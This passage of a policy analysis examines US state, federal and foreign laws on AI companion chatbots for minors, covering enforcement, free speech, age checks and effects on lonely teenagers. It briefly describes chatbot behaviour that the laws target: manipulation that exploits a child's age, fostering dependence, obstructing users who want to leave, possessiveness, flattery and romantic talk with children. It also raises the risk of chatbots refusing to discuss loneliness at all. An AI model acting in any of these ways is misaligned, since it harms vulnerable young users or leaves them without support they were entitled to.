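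California's time limits are on by default and stay on if no parent has linked an account, whereas parental controls usually protect children only if parents use them. California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Online Safety Controls* (2026) cites reports that fewer than 1% of minors on Snapchat and Discord had a parent using the monitoring tools, and that fewer than 10% of teenagers' Instagram accounts had supervision at the end of 2022. If parents are as uninvolved with chatbots, most children will keep the limits. A child can still start a second session after the first hour, because the law doesn't define how long a break has to be, and can spend two hours a day with one company's chatbots and another two with a rival's.

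SB 1119 also requires independent audits, the first by 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million don't need one before 2032. The 2029 deadline therefore applies to Meta but not to most specialist companion companies, such as Character.AI, which never earned more than $5.3 million a month.

### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. A company may not offer an AI system that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits a person's age, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers any AI system, including general assistants such as Meta AI.

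Significant harm is hard to prove. A single teaser probably doesn't qualify, so a regulator would have to show that hundreds together caused a child to lose sleep or friends. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative and addictive design, which could help if it doesn't require the same proof.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published more direct draft rules. They would bar providers of human-like AI from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and from obstructing users who want to leave. They would also require a reminder to pause after two hours and a guardian's consent before minors could use emotional companions. A regulator would need internal records to prove a company's design goal, but it could quickly test how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye.

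Australia's online safety codes deal mainly with content. Since March 2026, they have required companion services to keep minors away from sexual and self-harm material, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A companion that avoids this material could comply even if it acts possessively toward minors.

### Who can sue

A design rule is more effective if someone has a reason to enforce it. SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. SB 1119 lets children and parents recover only their actual losses, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek larger penalties under SB 1119, at $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones. If a negligent release affected 10,000 children, the company could owe $50 million.

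In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the new law. A February 2026 version of the bill, summarised by BillTrack50, let individuals sue for damages, but the legislature later removed that provision. New York had made a similar choice in 2025. Pluribus News reports that the state's first companion law left out proposals to require parents' permission and to make companies liable for chatbots that promote self-harm.

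New York's penalty is $25,000 per violation, and the total could become very large because the law doesn't define whether a violation is one message, one child or one feature. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. But only the attorney general's office can enforce the law, and it has to choose its cases. A family whose case it doesn't take must rely on older law.

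The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. A family could then argue that a system's design was defective, as with a faulty car seat, without having to find a statute against the particular behaviour. Megan Garcia's product claims survived an early challenge without such a law, but her case ended in a settlement, so other courts still have to decide whether AI systems count as products.

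### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm to children. The answers could reveal much of what the companies measure but don't publish.

Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* (2025), whose authors include two former FTC officials, mentions the FTC's inquiry among several government responses to the reports about Meta's content standards. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024. At that pace, the report on companions would come out in mid-2029.

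The FTC's inquiry is a study, so the companies face no penalty for what they reveal about their business models, but the FTC can use what it learns to open an investigation later. The Georgetown paper also suggests protecting whistleblowers and giving researchers controlled access to the models. Either could bring out some of the same evidence sooner.

### Federal law against state law

The SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, is partly a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes another bill, which would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children.

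The House and Senate disagree about how strict to be. The House passed a package of online safety bills in June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In November, senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

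A federal law could cancel the states' rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, and his December 2025 order said that the federal law he wanted should leave state child safety rules in place.

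Supporters of a single standard argue that differing laws are expensive to follow and confusing for everyone. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns of a patchwork that would complicate compliance without protecting children well. New York's and California's rules on memory do conflict, so a company would have to build two versions or give every American teenager the stricter one.

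Large companies can afford two versions, and they already offer different features in different countries. The cost is harder for a start-up with ten employees to bear. Differences between state laws give Congress a reason to pass a good national standard, but they don't justify removing the states' rules before one exists. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) also maps companion laws in other states, so any override would affect more than the two described here.

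### Free speech

Companies that challenge these laws will probably argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech. Judge Anne Conway rejected this defence for the time being in the Garcia case, though she let Character.AI invoke its users' right to receive speech. No appeals court reviewed her decision, and other judges don't have to follow it.

The ruling is also an imperfect guide to the new statutes. Garcia sought compensation for a particular death, while New York forbids whole categories of replies to every minor in the state. The Supreme Court has rejected some laws of this kind, including California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which it struck down in 2011. In 2025 it upheld age checks for pornographic websites, but that decision may not extend to laws restricting flattery.

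Rules on how a chatbot works are probably easier to defend in court than rules on what it may say. A court could see a time limit or a ban on push notifications as regulating a function rather than speech. New York's ban on outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions" is more vulnerable to a legal challenge. The state would have to explain, for example, why it is dangerous for a 16-year-old to ask a chatbot which of two novels is better and get an opinion.

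Vague wording makes this worse. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that tells a girl her essay is strong may be flattering her or judging the essay accurately. California's wording, which bans praise only when it is excessive and disproportionate to the context, is easier to defend. Under both laws, if a court strikes down one rule, the others stand, so the ban on claiming to be human could survive even if the ban on opinions does not.

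### The privacy cost of age checks

To treat minors differently, a company has to know which users are minors, so it has to check adults too. New York lets a company take a user's word about their age only if they say they are a minor. Everyone else must pass an age check before a chatbot can flatter them or remember their personal troubles. The company must offer more than one way to do this, including one that doesn't require a government document or that keeps the user anonymous. It must delete the data immediately afterwards, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

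These conditions reduce the privacy risk without removing it. California lets a company rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store passes on, so the company never sees a document. The bracket may be wrong if a child uses a parent's old tablet. Alternatively, a company can skip the age check and give everyone the children's protections. A homework app could easily do this, but a company that sells AI romantic partners could not, because adults would also lose romance and long conversations.

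Neither state punishes a company simply because a child gets past a proper check. The New Mexico order is stricter because it requires Meta to "prevent" romantic conversations with minors.

### Teenagers with nobody else to talk to

Limits on companions could hurt teenagers who rely on them for support. Ambrose warns against cutting children off from useful tools and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told Huamani and Ortutay that a two-hour limit is harder to justify for AI than for social media, because teenagers also use AI for tutoring.

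This objection is strongest against the GUARD Act, which would take companions away from minors altogether. It is weaker against SB 1119, which leaves the chatbot available and lets parents extend the time limit. A teenager whose parents won't help can still use it for two hours a day. California's law also states that chatbots may give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

But companies may become too cautious. SB 1119 requires them to prevent a chatbot from "encouraging reliance" on it for emotional support. A good response to a boy who says he has no friends would be sympathetic and suggest a person he could talk to, but it would be cheaper and legally safer for a company to refuse to discuss the subject and show him a helpline number. If every company did this, the law would appear successful without making the boy any less lonely.

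Alerting parents raises a similar problem for children who are afraid of them. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text is more flexible. When the threat is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line, and it shouldn't notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. A company will rarely know enough about a family to judge that risk, so the crisis line is probably the better choice for a child it knows only from a few messages.
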